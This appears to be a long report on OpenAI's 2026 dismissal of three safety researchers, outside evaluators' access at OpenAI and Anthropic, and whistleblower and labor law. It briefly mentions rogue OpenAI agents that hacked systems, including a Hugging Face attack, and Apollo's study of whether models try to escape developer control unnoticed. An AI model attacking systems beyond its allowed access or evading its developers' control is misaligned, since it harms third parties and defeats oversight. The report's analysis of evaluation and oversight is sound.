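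OpenAI has given much the same explanation in several statements. Its first accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, without linking the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

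On 7 October, a day before the researchers published their letter, one of the company's research leaders told staff in a memo that OpenAI strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns. On 9 October the company publicly called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported.

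### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

Both sides agree that OpenAI was looking for a leak, that it examined the researchers' contacts with outsiders, and that some of those contacts took place on an app the company hadn't approved. They also agree on what should happen next. The letter asked OpenAI to admit outside safety auditors as it had promised, to keep models' reasoning readable, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside experts.

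OpenAI and the researchers disagree about whether the researchers broke any rules. OpenAI says its policies are clear. Korbak and colleagues say that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, that the company was making up its internal policies as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they were at the time. Both descriptions of the policies could be true, because OpenAI might have had a clear general rule about confidential information but no rule for an employee whose job was to help outsiders investigate the company.

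Outsiders don't know what information OpenAI believes it lost. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned architecture. The letter mentions a rumor inside OpenAI that the researchers had shared a memo meant for the board. The researchers say that nobody put this allegation to them and that it is based on a mistake. If OpenAI believes the rumor, that might explain its talk of a wider breach, but the company hasn't confirmed that it does.

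OpenAI may have lawful and ordinary reasons for saying so little. Companies rarely publish evidence against former employees, who could sue, and OpenAI may not want the real source of the leak to learn how much it knows. Mowshowitz accepts that such reasons may exist, but notes that OpenAI had told Aschenbrenner exactly which action he was fired for, and that this made the company look worse. If OpenAI learned from that, it would say less the next time whether or not it was in the right.

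By the end of November, the three researchers had commented on the subject again only to criticize OpenAI's plans for outside evaluators, and the company had not published any evidence against the researchers. Congressman Greg Casar had promised to demand an explanation. California's attorney general sued OpenAI that month over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents, accusing it of putting growth before safety. The suit is about the company's agents, but it could make public internal documents that help explain the dismissals.

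### Reprisal for advocacy

Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he kept warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Some circumstances fit his account. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who said Korbak and the two people fired with him were central to OpenAI's most important safety work of recent months, including "pacing", the Hugging Face investigation and the effort to agree on a standard for readable reasoning. OpenAI fired all three together, for reasons that seem to have little in common, and gave them nothing in writing. A manager who wanted to remove three critics might well have used a leak investigation to find grounds for firing them.

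But their opinions weren't unusual enough to explain why OpenAI fired these three. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", and the company had endorsed it. Pachocki had publicly expressed the same worry about readable reasoning. OpenAI also questioned other employees in the investigation, and no report says that it fired them. To tell whether advocacy distinguished the three, outsiders would need to know how outspoken the others were and how they had communicated with Greenblatt.

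That all three were critics is weaker evidence of deliberate targeting than it looks, because the investigators were interested in people who talked to an outside safety researcher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 employees had been in touch with him and that 16 of them had publicly expressed alarm about AI. If OpenAI had picked three of the 20 at random, the chance that all three were critics would be about one half. If it had picked three at random from a workforce in which one in ten was a critic, the chance would be one in a thousand. Comparing the three with OpenAI's whole staff therefore makes the choice look far more deliberate than the facts support.

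If OpenAI did punish advocacy, it would be an extreme version of sidelining critics, by dismissing them rather than through a reorganization. This would be retaliation, and would count as a wider backlash only if colleagues who had kept quiet also lost access or standing.

### Enforcement of confidentiality rules

On OpenAI's account, none of the four mechanisms was at work. It says that it had valuable designs to protect and was trying to trace a leak when it found that some employees had discussed sensitive matters through an unapproved channel, in messages that deleted themselves. When messages are deleted, an employee also can't prove what she didn't say. An employer could find this intolerable whatever it thought of the employees' opinions.

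This reading doesn't easily explain why the response was so severe. Korbak said that people across Silicon Valley regard disappearing messages on Signal as a basic security practice. If so, some of OpenAI's product engineers and executives presumably use them too, and the company could answer the suspicion of bias by showing that it had treated those who discussed confidential work the same way. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI insists that it is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes, so it must believe that these were something worse, but it hasn't shown outsiders why.

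Whistleblower law probably wouldn't settle the question. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, said that existing law protects California whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a matter inside the company, but not those who take information to private groups or the press. He withheld judgment on whether the firings were right. OpenAI could therefore have fired the employees out of resentment without breaking the law.

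### Distrust of ties to outside safety groups

A third possibility is that OpenAI had come to see its researchers' ties to METR, Redwood and Apollo as a danger in themselves and acted for that reason. Korbak and Balesni say they were told this, and it fits the course of the investigation, which began with a suspected outsider and worked back to the employees who knew him. The first report of the dismissals, citing people familiar with the matter, also said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with a safety organization.

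OpenAI's official statements don't give this reason, and it doesn't explain Wang's dismissal well. The reason she heard concerned an executive's inbox, though she had worked at the British government's AI Security Institute and knew people in the same circles. OpenAI could also see those ties when it hired all three. If the ties alone had bothered the company, it could have declined to hire them.

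A leak can change how a company sees its researchers' outside ties, though. Before September, a researcher's friends at METR or Redwood were useful because they knew how to investigate a rogue agent. Afterwards they were people who might pass on a secret, and an executive would have found it hard to keep the benefit without the risk. That concern wouldn't require any hostility to safety itself.

This reading supports the case about backlash most directly. It would mean that managers distrusted safety teams and were doing something like affiliation screening on current employees instead of applicants. They would also have a reason to restrict information, because they would see every safety researcher with friends at an outside evaluator as a possible leak. But the cause would be the safety community's close relationships and one newspaper story, not organized pressure on managers.

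A mixture of the second and third readings seems most likely. The leak gave OpenAI an ordinary reason to investigate, and distrust of outside contacts probably made it less willing to excuse what it found. Advocacy may have made the decision easier for someone, but there is no direct evidence of that.

### Organizing or authorized work

Most of the conduct that OpenAI is known to have objected to was work it had assigned or allowed. It had named Korbak to the team that dealt with METR and given Wang the inbox. Balesni says he kept his managers informed about the proposal on readable reasoning and understood that senior people supported it. If he is right, OpenAI's leaders encouraged him to do the work, and the company later objected to how he did it and perhaps to whom he trusted.

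Balesni's own explanation comes closest to describing punishment for organizing. He wrote that the three were "pushing internally for industry-wide commitments" to keep reasoning readable, which required daily contact with third parties. They were dismissed even though they used the mild kind of organized pressure that opponents of public campaigns recommend, with a written proposal, senior allies and no threats.

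This means that p0 in the break-even formula, the chance that staff lose managers' trust without organizing, is larger than many people who advise quiet work assume. It may be larger still for staff whose job is to deal with outsiders. The dismissals don't show that organizers would have been safer, because OpenAI could have responded even more harshly if the researchers had taken the same proposal to the press.

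### Fear among those who stayed

In their letter, the researchers worried mainly about their former colleagues. If behavior that was normal in September became grounds for dismissal in October, they wrote, everyone at OpenAI had to guess what was allowed. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang thought the message to remaining staff was that anyone who did either "could be next, without being told why".

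Former employees not involved in the case had a similar impression. Pamela Mishkin, who had announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff three weeks earlier, said the firings would have a chilling effect on any dissent. Girish Sastry wrote that OpenAI had often given vague explanations and waited for people to forget.

All of this testimony comes from people who had left, some of whom have a grievance. Nobody still employed at OpenAI has said publicly that they raised fewer concerns after October, and Mowshowitz noted that current staff hadn't commented at all. Fear could explain their silence, but so could a company lawyer's advice not to discuss a personnel matter, or evidence that had satisfied them. Better evidence would be the number of concerns employees raised internally before and after the dismissals, which OpenAI could count.

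The dismissals probably had some effect on other employees even if OpenAI acted fairly. Understanding AI points out that a company that had fired people for raising concerns would deny it, so employees learn very little from OpenAI's denial. An employee who can't find out what the three did wrong can't be confident that she won't do the same. She may stay away from any conversation that resembles theirs, including many that the company would have welcomed.

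Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI could repair the damage only by making a sacrifice or taking some other credible step, such as promoting people who criticize it. He thought clear and generous rules on contact with outside safety groups would be an important early test. The researchers had also asked for such rules.

### OpenAI's program for outside evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two were new to this kind of work at OpenAI. Altman had promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", but the terms he offered in November were much narrower.

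Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most detailed of the four arrangements. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to escape their developers' control and whether anyone would notice. They may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if anyone else approaches them, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seemed able to interview employees at all.

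These restrictions affect staff as well as evaluators. Suppose a researcher who isn't on the list notices that a monitor has stopped working and her manager doesn't seem to care. She can't raise it in confidence with Apollo's on-site team, because OpenAI would learn of the conversation first. Managers also decide who is on the list, so they could leave out a critic without demoting her or telling her why.

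The list does have one advantage, which is that approved employees know they may talk to the evaluators. Korbak apparently wasn't certain in the summer that he was allowed to. The list is a narrow version of the clear rule that the three researchers had requested.

Apollo did win some protection. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its two reports, but can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affected its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Seven weeks earlier, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo had argued that useful outside testing required the same access as an employee. It accepted less, presumably because it now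 thought some access was better than holding out for full access.

The other agreements are smaller or vaguer. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, and the two intend to arrange a longer assessment in early 2027, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked more like contract work than oversight, and noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.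 He welcomed all four projects but complained that none would check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

OpenAI responds that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A spokeswoman told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company also says it shares some of the resources its own researchers use, including unreleased models, source code and training data.

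The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. It didn't, but they regard the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. The dismissals probably didn't cause that retreat, because OpenAI was reluctant to let outsiders in before it suspected these researchers of anything. Balesni says that in the week he left, outside auditors were already negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer. METR's first inquiry at OpenAI, in the summer, had begun with only two days on site and ended with six.

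### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced a more generous arrangement on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said it wanted to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. METR's team at Anthropic is the same size as Apollo's at OpenAI, so the two are easy to compare.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
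| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Internal systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can use | Selected models, data and monitoring records, without Slack |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved employees; OpenAI hears of any others first |
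| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | What OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR can criticize | Redactions of confidential material; staff remarks need confirmation |

Anthropic asked its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An employee worried about a model can therefore tell an outside evaluator as part of her ordinary work. At OpenAI, two researchers say they lost their jobs over how they shared information with people outside the company.

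The comparison makes Anthropic look a little better than it should, because METR has the highest of the company's three levels of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs the company's approval before it can publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* also reported that both companies had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open only as the talks went on.

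Giving evaluators access doesn't guarantee that the public learns much either. In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers have to trust METR's judgment, though they know how much evidence is missing.

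### Leaks, competition and the arrest of an engineer

OpenAI had reasons to tighten its secrecy that were unrelated to its safety staff. The Information's article concerned the design of a model that rivals would like to copy. Anthropic also withholds model architecture from METR, citing a high risk of leaks, although it had no comparable quarrel with its own safety researchers. Competition is the simplest explanation for why both companies protect this information.

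On 13 October the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen accused of hiding an audio recorder in a meeting room that executives used. According to court filings described in UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' trips to Saudi Arabia and the officials they might meet there. The reported charge concerns the recording device, although people have called this an espionage case, and no court has convicted him.

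The arrest came about two weeks after the dismissals, so it can't easily explain them unless OpenAI already knew about the recorder and was worried. It could help explain the November restrictions. An executive who had just learned that a colleague may have bugged her meeting room would be reluctant to give a dozen visitors broad access to the company's chat, and she would probably have been wary of any new outsiders, whoever had vouched for them.

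Legal exposure is another possible motive. California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI around the time of the dismissals, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it and other AI companies, and the state sued in the same month as the evaluators' program. Anything an evaluator read on Slack or heard from an unhappy employee could be used in court. Lawyers would have advised limiting evaluators' access to Slack and to employees even if OpenAI had fully trusted its safety staff.

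But OpenAI could have kept its designs secret without all of these limits. Anthropic withholds its architecture and still encourages its staff to talk to METR. The approved list keeps evaluators from hearing complaints as well as trade secrets. Whatever OpenAI intended, the list affects safety researchers most, because they have the most reason to talk to evaluators.

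## Protections that could lower the cost of organizing

U.S. federal, California and EU laws make it riskier for a company to fire or demote someone who organizes or reports a danger. They offer very little protection when an executive stops consulting a safety team, a manager cuts back access to test results, or a recruiter passes over an applicant without saying why. Staff and companies could try other protections, but few have a track record at AI companies.

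### What American labor law covers

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together over their working conditions, with or without a union. *Concerted Activity*, a guide from the National Labor Relations Board, lists examples such as circulating a petition, refusing together to work in unsafe conditions, and taking a workplace problem to the employer, a government agency or the media. An employer can't fire, discipline or threaten people for doing these things, or coercively question them about it. One employee acting alone can also be protected if she brings a group complaint or tries to get colleagues to act.

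The test for what counts as "concerted" changes with the board's members, whom the president appoints. According to OnLabor, a labor-law blog, the board replaced a narrow 2019 test with a broader one in 2023, in the case of an employee fired for voicing concerns about Covid-19. A later board could narrow the test again.

The act doesn't protect supervisors. Congress excluded them in 1947, reasoning that employers are entitled to the loyalty of the people who act on their behalf. A supervisor is someone who uses independent judgment to hire, fire, discipline, assign or direct other workers. Courts also exclude managers who make company policy. Both exclusions depend on a person's actual duties, and employers sometimes apply them too broadly. LRI Online's *Friday Five* describes the case of an instructor who lost his job after complaining about safety at a site where bullet fragments had struck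 workers. His employer argued that he was a manager, but a federal appeals court disagreed and ruled for him.

At an AI company, a researcher who runs her own experiments is probably legally protected when she organizes, while an evaluation team leader who assigns other people's work probably isn't. If they sign the same letter, the company may be free to fire the team leader but not the researcher. The safety staff with the most influence therefore tend to have the least protection.

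### Which safety demands count as working conditions

The act most easily covers demands about discipline, whistleblower protection or a safety team's workload. It is less certain to cover demands for outside audits, though Alexander thinks it does. It probably doesn't cover a demand to cancel a model or a military contract. According to Astral Codex Ten, fear that AI will kill everyone doesn't change this, because legal theory treats a general disaster as a workplace issue only if it would harm working conditions more than it would harm everything else.

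Two Supreme Court decisions give a rough idea of the limits of legal protection. In 1978 the court ruled that employees may appeal to people outside their workplace, including on political questions that affect them as workers, but that the connection to their work can become too remote for the appeal to be protected. In 1953 it allowed a television station to fire technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programs without mentioning their labor dispute. A public letter that only calls the company's model dangerous looks a lot like those leaflets. "A Right to Warn" would have been easier to defend than the letters on military use, because it asked for protections for employees.

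The act also doesn't permit anyone to reveal trade secrets. If OpenAI could prove that the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 had shared confidential designs, labor law probably wouldn't protect them from dismissal, even though they had been pressing together for a policy change.

### How long the remedies take

The closest comparison to a staff letter at an AI company is the internal letter that SpaceX employees circulated in June 2022, which criticized Elon Musk's public behavior. The company fired several people connected with writing it. The Los Angeles Times article *Criticizing Elon Musk got SpaceX employees fired, complaint to NLRB says* (2022) describes the procedure that followed. Workers file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, and regional officials investigate. If the officials find merit and can't arrange a settlement, they issue a complaint. A judge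 then hears the case, and the losing side can appeal to the board and then to a federal court.

The SpaceX workers filed their charge in November 2022. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) issued its complaint in January 2024, about a year and a half after the firings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk's SpaceX illegally fired workers who criticized him, NLRB alleges* (2024). SpaceX then challenged the board's constitutionality, and in August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order that had stopped the case.

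A large company loses little money even if a fired worker wins her case. The National Labor Relations Board can order the company to reinstate her and pay her lost wages, minus what she earned elsewhere, but it generally can't impose punitive damages or hold executives personally liable. Suppose a researcher on $1.2 million a year is fired and finds an equally well-paid job two months later. Leaving aside any shares she lost, the company owes her about $200,000, whether the case takes one year or five. Because rivals hire AI researchers so quickly, this remedy deters AI companies less than it would deter companies whose fired workers stay unemployed.

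The board has also functioned poorly. The Nation (2025) reported that in February 2025, amid a union campaign, GlobalLogic fired a leading organizer among the contract workers who rate AI output for Google, and that he had little recourse because the Trump administration had incapacitated the board. In April 2026, an OnLabor headline reported that the board's new docketing system was leading to case dismissals.

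Labor law has done more to limit agreements that silence people who leave. In 2023 the board ruled against severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, and that ruling still stood as of a review by the law firm Perkins Coie (2026). However, the board's legal office has withdrawn a memo that opposed overbroad noncompete agreements on the grounds that they discourage workers from threatening to resign together.

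### California's whistleblower rules

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train the largest models. Its whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, protects a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law's safety rules or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. She can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate.

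SB 53's definitions are narrow. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and a court may have to decide. A catastrophic risk is one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

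Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law didn't cover the hacks by OpenAI's agents that summer. To be protected, an employee who had warned the state in June about weak containment would have needed reason to believe that the danger was far greater than the harm that followed, or that OpenAI was breaking the law in some other way. LawAI worries that people will stay silent because they can't make this kind of estimate confidently.

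The law protects qualifying employees more strongly than the federal labor act does. Once a dismissed employee shows that her report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. A court can issue an injunction before the case ends, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to. The court doesn't have to suspend the injunction during an appeal. In principle she could get help within weeks, but no publicly reported case has yet tested this.

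The law has serious gaps, though. LawAI notes that it excludes contractors and outside evaluators, and that the state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, although employees can also sue for damages. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. The law also does not protect employees who take their concerns to a newspaper or to METR, or who sign a petition that discloses nothing.

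California's older whistleblower law lets any employee report a violation of SB 53 to the government. Violations include a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. If staff persuaded such a company to add a promise about evaluators or staffing to that framework, the whistleblower law would protect any employee who reported the company for breaking it. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI as a large developer under SB 53, based on public information.

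### Protection in the European Union

The EU has the broadest protection on paper. Since 2 August 2026 its 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers employees, contractors and some job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the report. It forbids reprisals including taking away duties, bad appraisals, ostracism and blacklisting within an industry. A whistleblower who shows that she made a report and then suffered harm doesn't have to prove the employer's motive, because the employer must justify what it did. She may also go to the press if the authorities don't act in time, or if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger.

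Of these laws, only this one names something like sidelining and affiliation screening. But it protects people who report a breach of EU law, and a letter calling for slower development usually doesn't allege one. It also operates through member states' national laws, while most of the staff in the disputes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked in California or London. No frontier company employee is known to have relied on it.

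### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and a worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back and receive double the lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. These summaries include no threshold of 50 deaths like the one in SB 53, so the bill would cover many more warnings.

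Grassley tried to pass the AI whistleblower bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

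A different federal bill could weaken existing protection. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act would replace state frontier safety laws, including California's, with federal rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) described a rewrite in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

Even under a strong federal law, retaliation would still be hard to prove. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that almost nobody can prove that OpenAI fired its safety executive Ryan Beiermeister in retaliation, and that colleagues will draw their own conclusions from this.

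### What the laws leave out

| Backlash | What the law may reach | What it usually misses | What else might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of safety teams | Punishment of a particular employee | An executive's choice of whom to consult | Formal sign-off; evaluators who hear from staff directly |
| Affiliation screening | Rejecting an applicant for union activity; blacklisting EU whistleblowers | Rejecting one for ties to effective altruism or a safety nonprofit | Outside checks of hiring records |
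| Restricted information | New limits imposed to punish organizers | The same limits with a plausible security reason | Written rules on access |
| Sidelining | Demotion or a serious loss of duties | Missing invitations and unanswered proposals | Guaranteed access for particular roles |

Managers can legally distrust people, and many of the ways they act on that distrust are hard to challenge. California courts ask whether an employer's action materially affected the terms or conditions of the job, and leaving someone out of one meeting rarely would. A long series of such slights might, but the employee would have to notice them and connect them to her protected activity. American labor law forbids an employer to punish a whole group because some members organized, so colleagues who took no part have some protection. The labor board would still have to show that this was the motive, and if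 a safety team lost access after a leak, the company could easily cite the leak as the reason.

Job applicants are even harder to protect. California forbids employers to adopt policies that control employees' political activities or affiliations, but a court would have to decide whether effective altruism counts as politics and whether the rule covers applicants. Britain banned blacklists of union members in 2010 after one was discovered in the construction industry, and several large builders apologized and paid compensation in 2016. By then some workers had lost many years of employment. Regulators would also have no files to find if a recruiter kept nothing in writing.

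### Numbers, scarcity and senior allies

Researchers who are hard to replace seem fairly safe from dismissal when they act in large groups, as Alexander expects, since none of the hundreds who signed letters on military use has publicly reported a reprisal. Smaller groups have done worse, including the people who wrote the SpaceX letter, the Google protesters of 2024 and three safety researchers at OpenAI. Organizers could reduce the risk by having many people share the drafting, so that no small group is obviously responsible.

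When nearly everyone signs a letter, managers can also learn more from who is missing. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* names four safety-minded employees who appear not to have signed the 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike. All four had left by the following May. Only Aschenbrenner was dismissed, and Leike and Kokotajlo gave other reasons for leaving, so their departures aren't evidence of punishment.

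Senior allies give a request weight, but the evidence that they protect anyone is weak. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, cites Mikita Balesni, who said he had worked with top executives and the board before OpenAI dismissed him. Supervisors can't rely on labor law for protection, so leading a campaign may be riskier for a vice president than for an ordinary engineer.

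A union contract could protect people more reliably. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason. A participant in the discussion of *What if AI safety employees unionised* points to just-cause clauses in collective agreements, which generally require an employer to defend a dismissal before an arbitrator. Such a clause would have forced OpenAI to show its evidence against the three researchers, at least in private. No frontier AI company is known to have a union contract covering its researchers, so nobody knows whether managers would respond by firing fewer critics or by sharing less information with them.

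### Company rules on speaking up

In its policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, OpenAI promises not to retaliate and offers employees several ways to report, including an anonymous hotline. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave staff a way to report breaches anonymously and ruled out non-disparagement terms that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These rules make it harder for a company to call an ordinary complaint disloyal. Neither company has published figures on the outcomes of the reports.

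OpenAI's policy didn't prevent the October 2026 dispute because it was about contact with outsiders during everyday work. The researchers say they had followed "working norms" for that contact, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Unwritten norms can change as soon as an executive gets angry, but a company has to change a written rule before it can fairly punish anyone under the new version.

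A useful rule would state which outside groups staff may talk to, which topics are off limits, which messaging apps are allowed and who can approve an exception. It would also promise that nobody will be penalized for contact that was permitted at the time. OpenAI's list of approved employees covers only the first of these points, and only for a few people. No frontier company has yet shown that detailed rules preserve trust after a leak, but the lack of them clearly did harm at OpenAI.

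### Anonymous channels

An anonymous channel protects an employee only while nobody can work out who she is. If only four people knew that a monitor had failed, a manager who reads an unsigned report about the failure can narrow its author to those four. Astral Codex Ten warns that companies also check how often each employee opened a leaked document, since someone agonizing over whether to leak it probably reads it more often than others do.

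California's law has a gap here too. LawAI points out that an employee may use the anonymous channel if she reports in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause to believe what she reported. An employee who used the channel correctly but had weak grounds could therefore have no claim under that section if her name got out.

Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the law firm investigating Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI gave employees no way to share information confidentially. Altman had just regained his job as chief executive, so employees with damaging evidence about him had good reason to keep it to themselves.

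Aviation has a better record. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report safety problems, but many were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports in 1976 and removes names before sharing them. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The system has since received more than two million reports. It works partly because pilots and airlines both want to prevent the errors being reported. An AI company might be less receptive to a report that its release schedule is reckless.

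### Evaluators who can speak to anyone

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to the aviation model, because the company encourages its staff to share information with people who don't report to its managers. If talking to an evaluator is normal, a manager can't infer from it whose side an employee is on. The arrangement began only in October 2026, and there is no public example yet of an employee who used it to raise a concern that managers had dismissed, or who suffered for trying.

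Reporting to an evaluator such as METR also depends on the company's goodwill, since SB 53 doesn't protect employees who report to evaluators or the evaluators themselves. A company that dislikes what METR hears can decline to renew the arrangement. A law protecting these reports would make employees safer, and longer contracts would make evaluators safer.

### Keeping organizers apart from sensitive access

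Staff could also divide the work. People who need access to unreleased models and confidential plans for their jobs would stay out of the campaign, while product engineers, former employees and others with less to lose would write the letters and talk to reporters. Similar reasoning underlies the American labor law that bars security guards from belonging to the same bargaining unit as the workers they police, since their loyalties might conflict.

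The arrangement would give a manager less reason to suspect the whole safety team. The experiments on radical flanks also found a benefit when people could clearly tell a radical group from a moderate one. Former employees have already taken on much of the risk, through "A Right to Warn" and by announcing the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Nobody has compared how access changed for colleagues who stayed out, so there is no evidence that this protected them.

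Keeping evaluators out of a campaign also has costs. They know the most about what a model can do, so the campaign's arguments would be weaker without them. Managers might come to treat staying out as a test of loyalty, and then the first evaluator to sign anything would stand out more than she would now. Employees have to choose this division themselves, since a company that ordered its safety staff not to organize would probably break the labor law that protects them.
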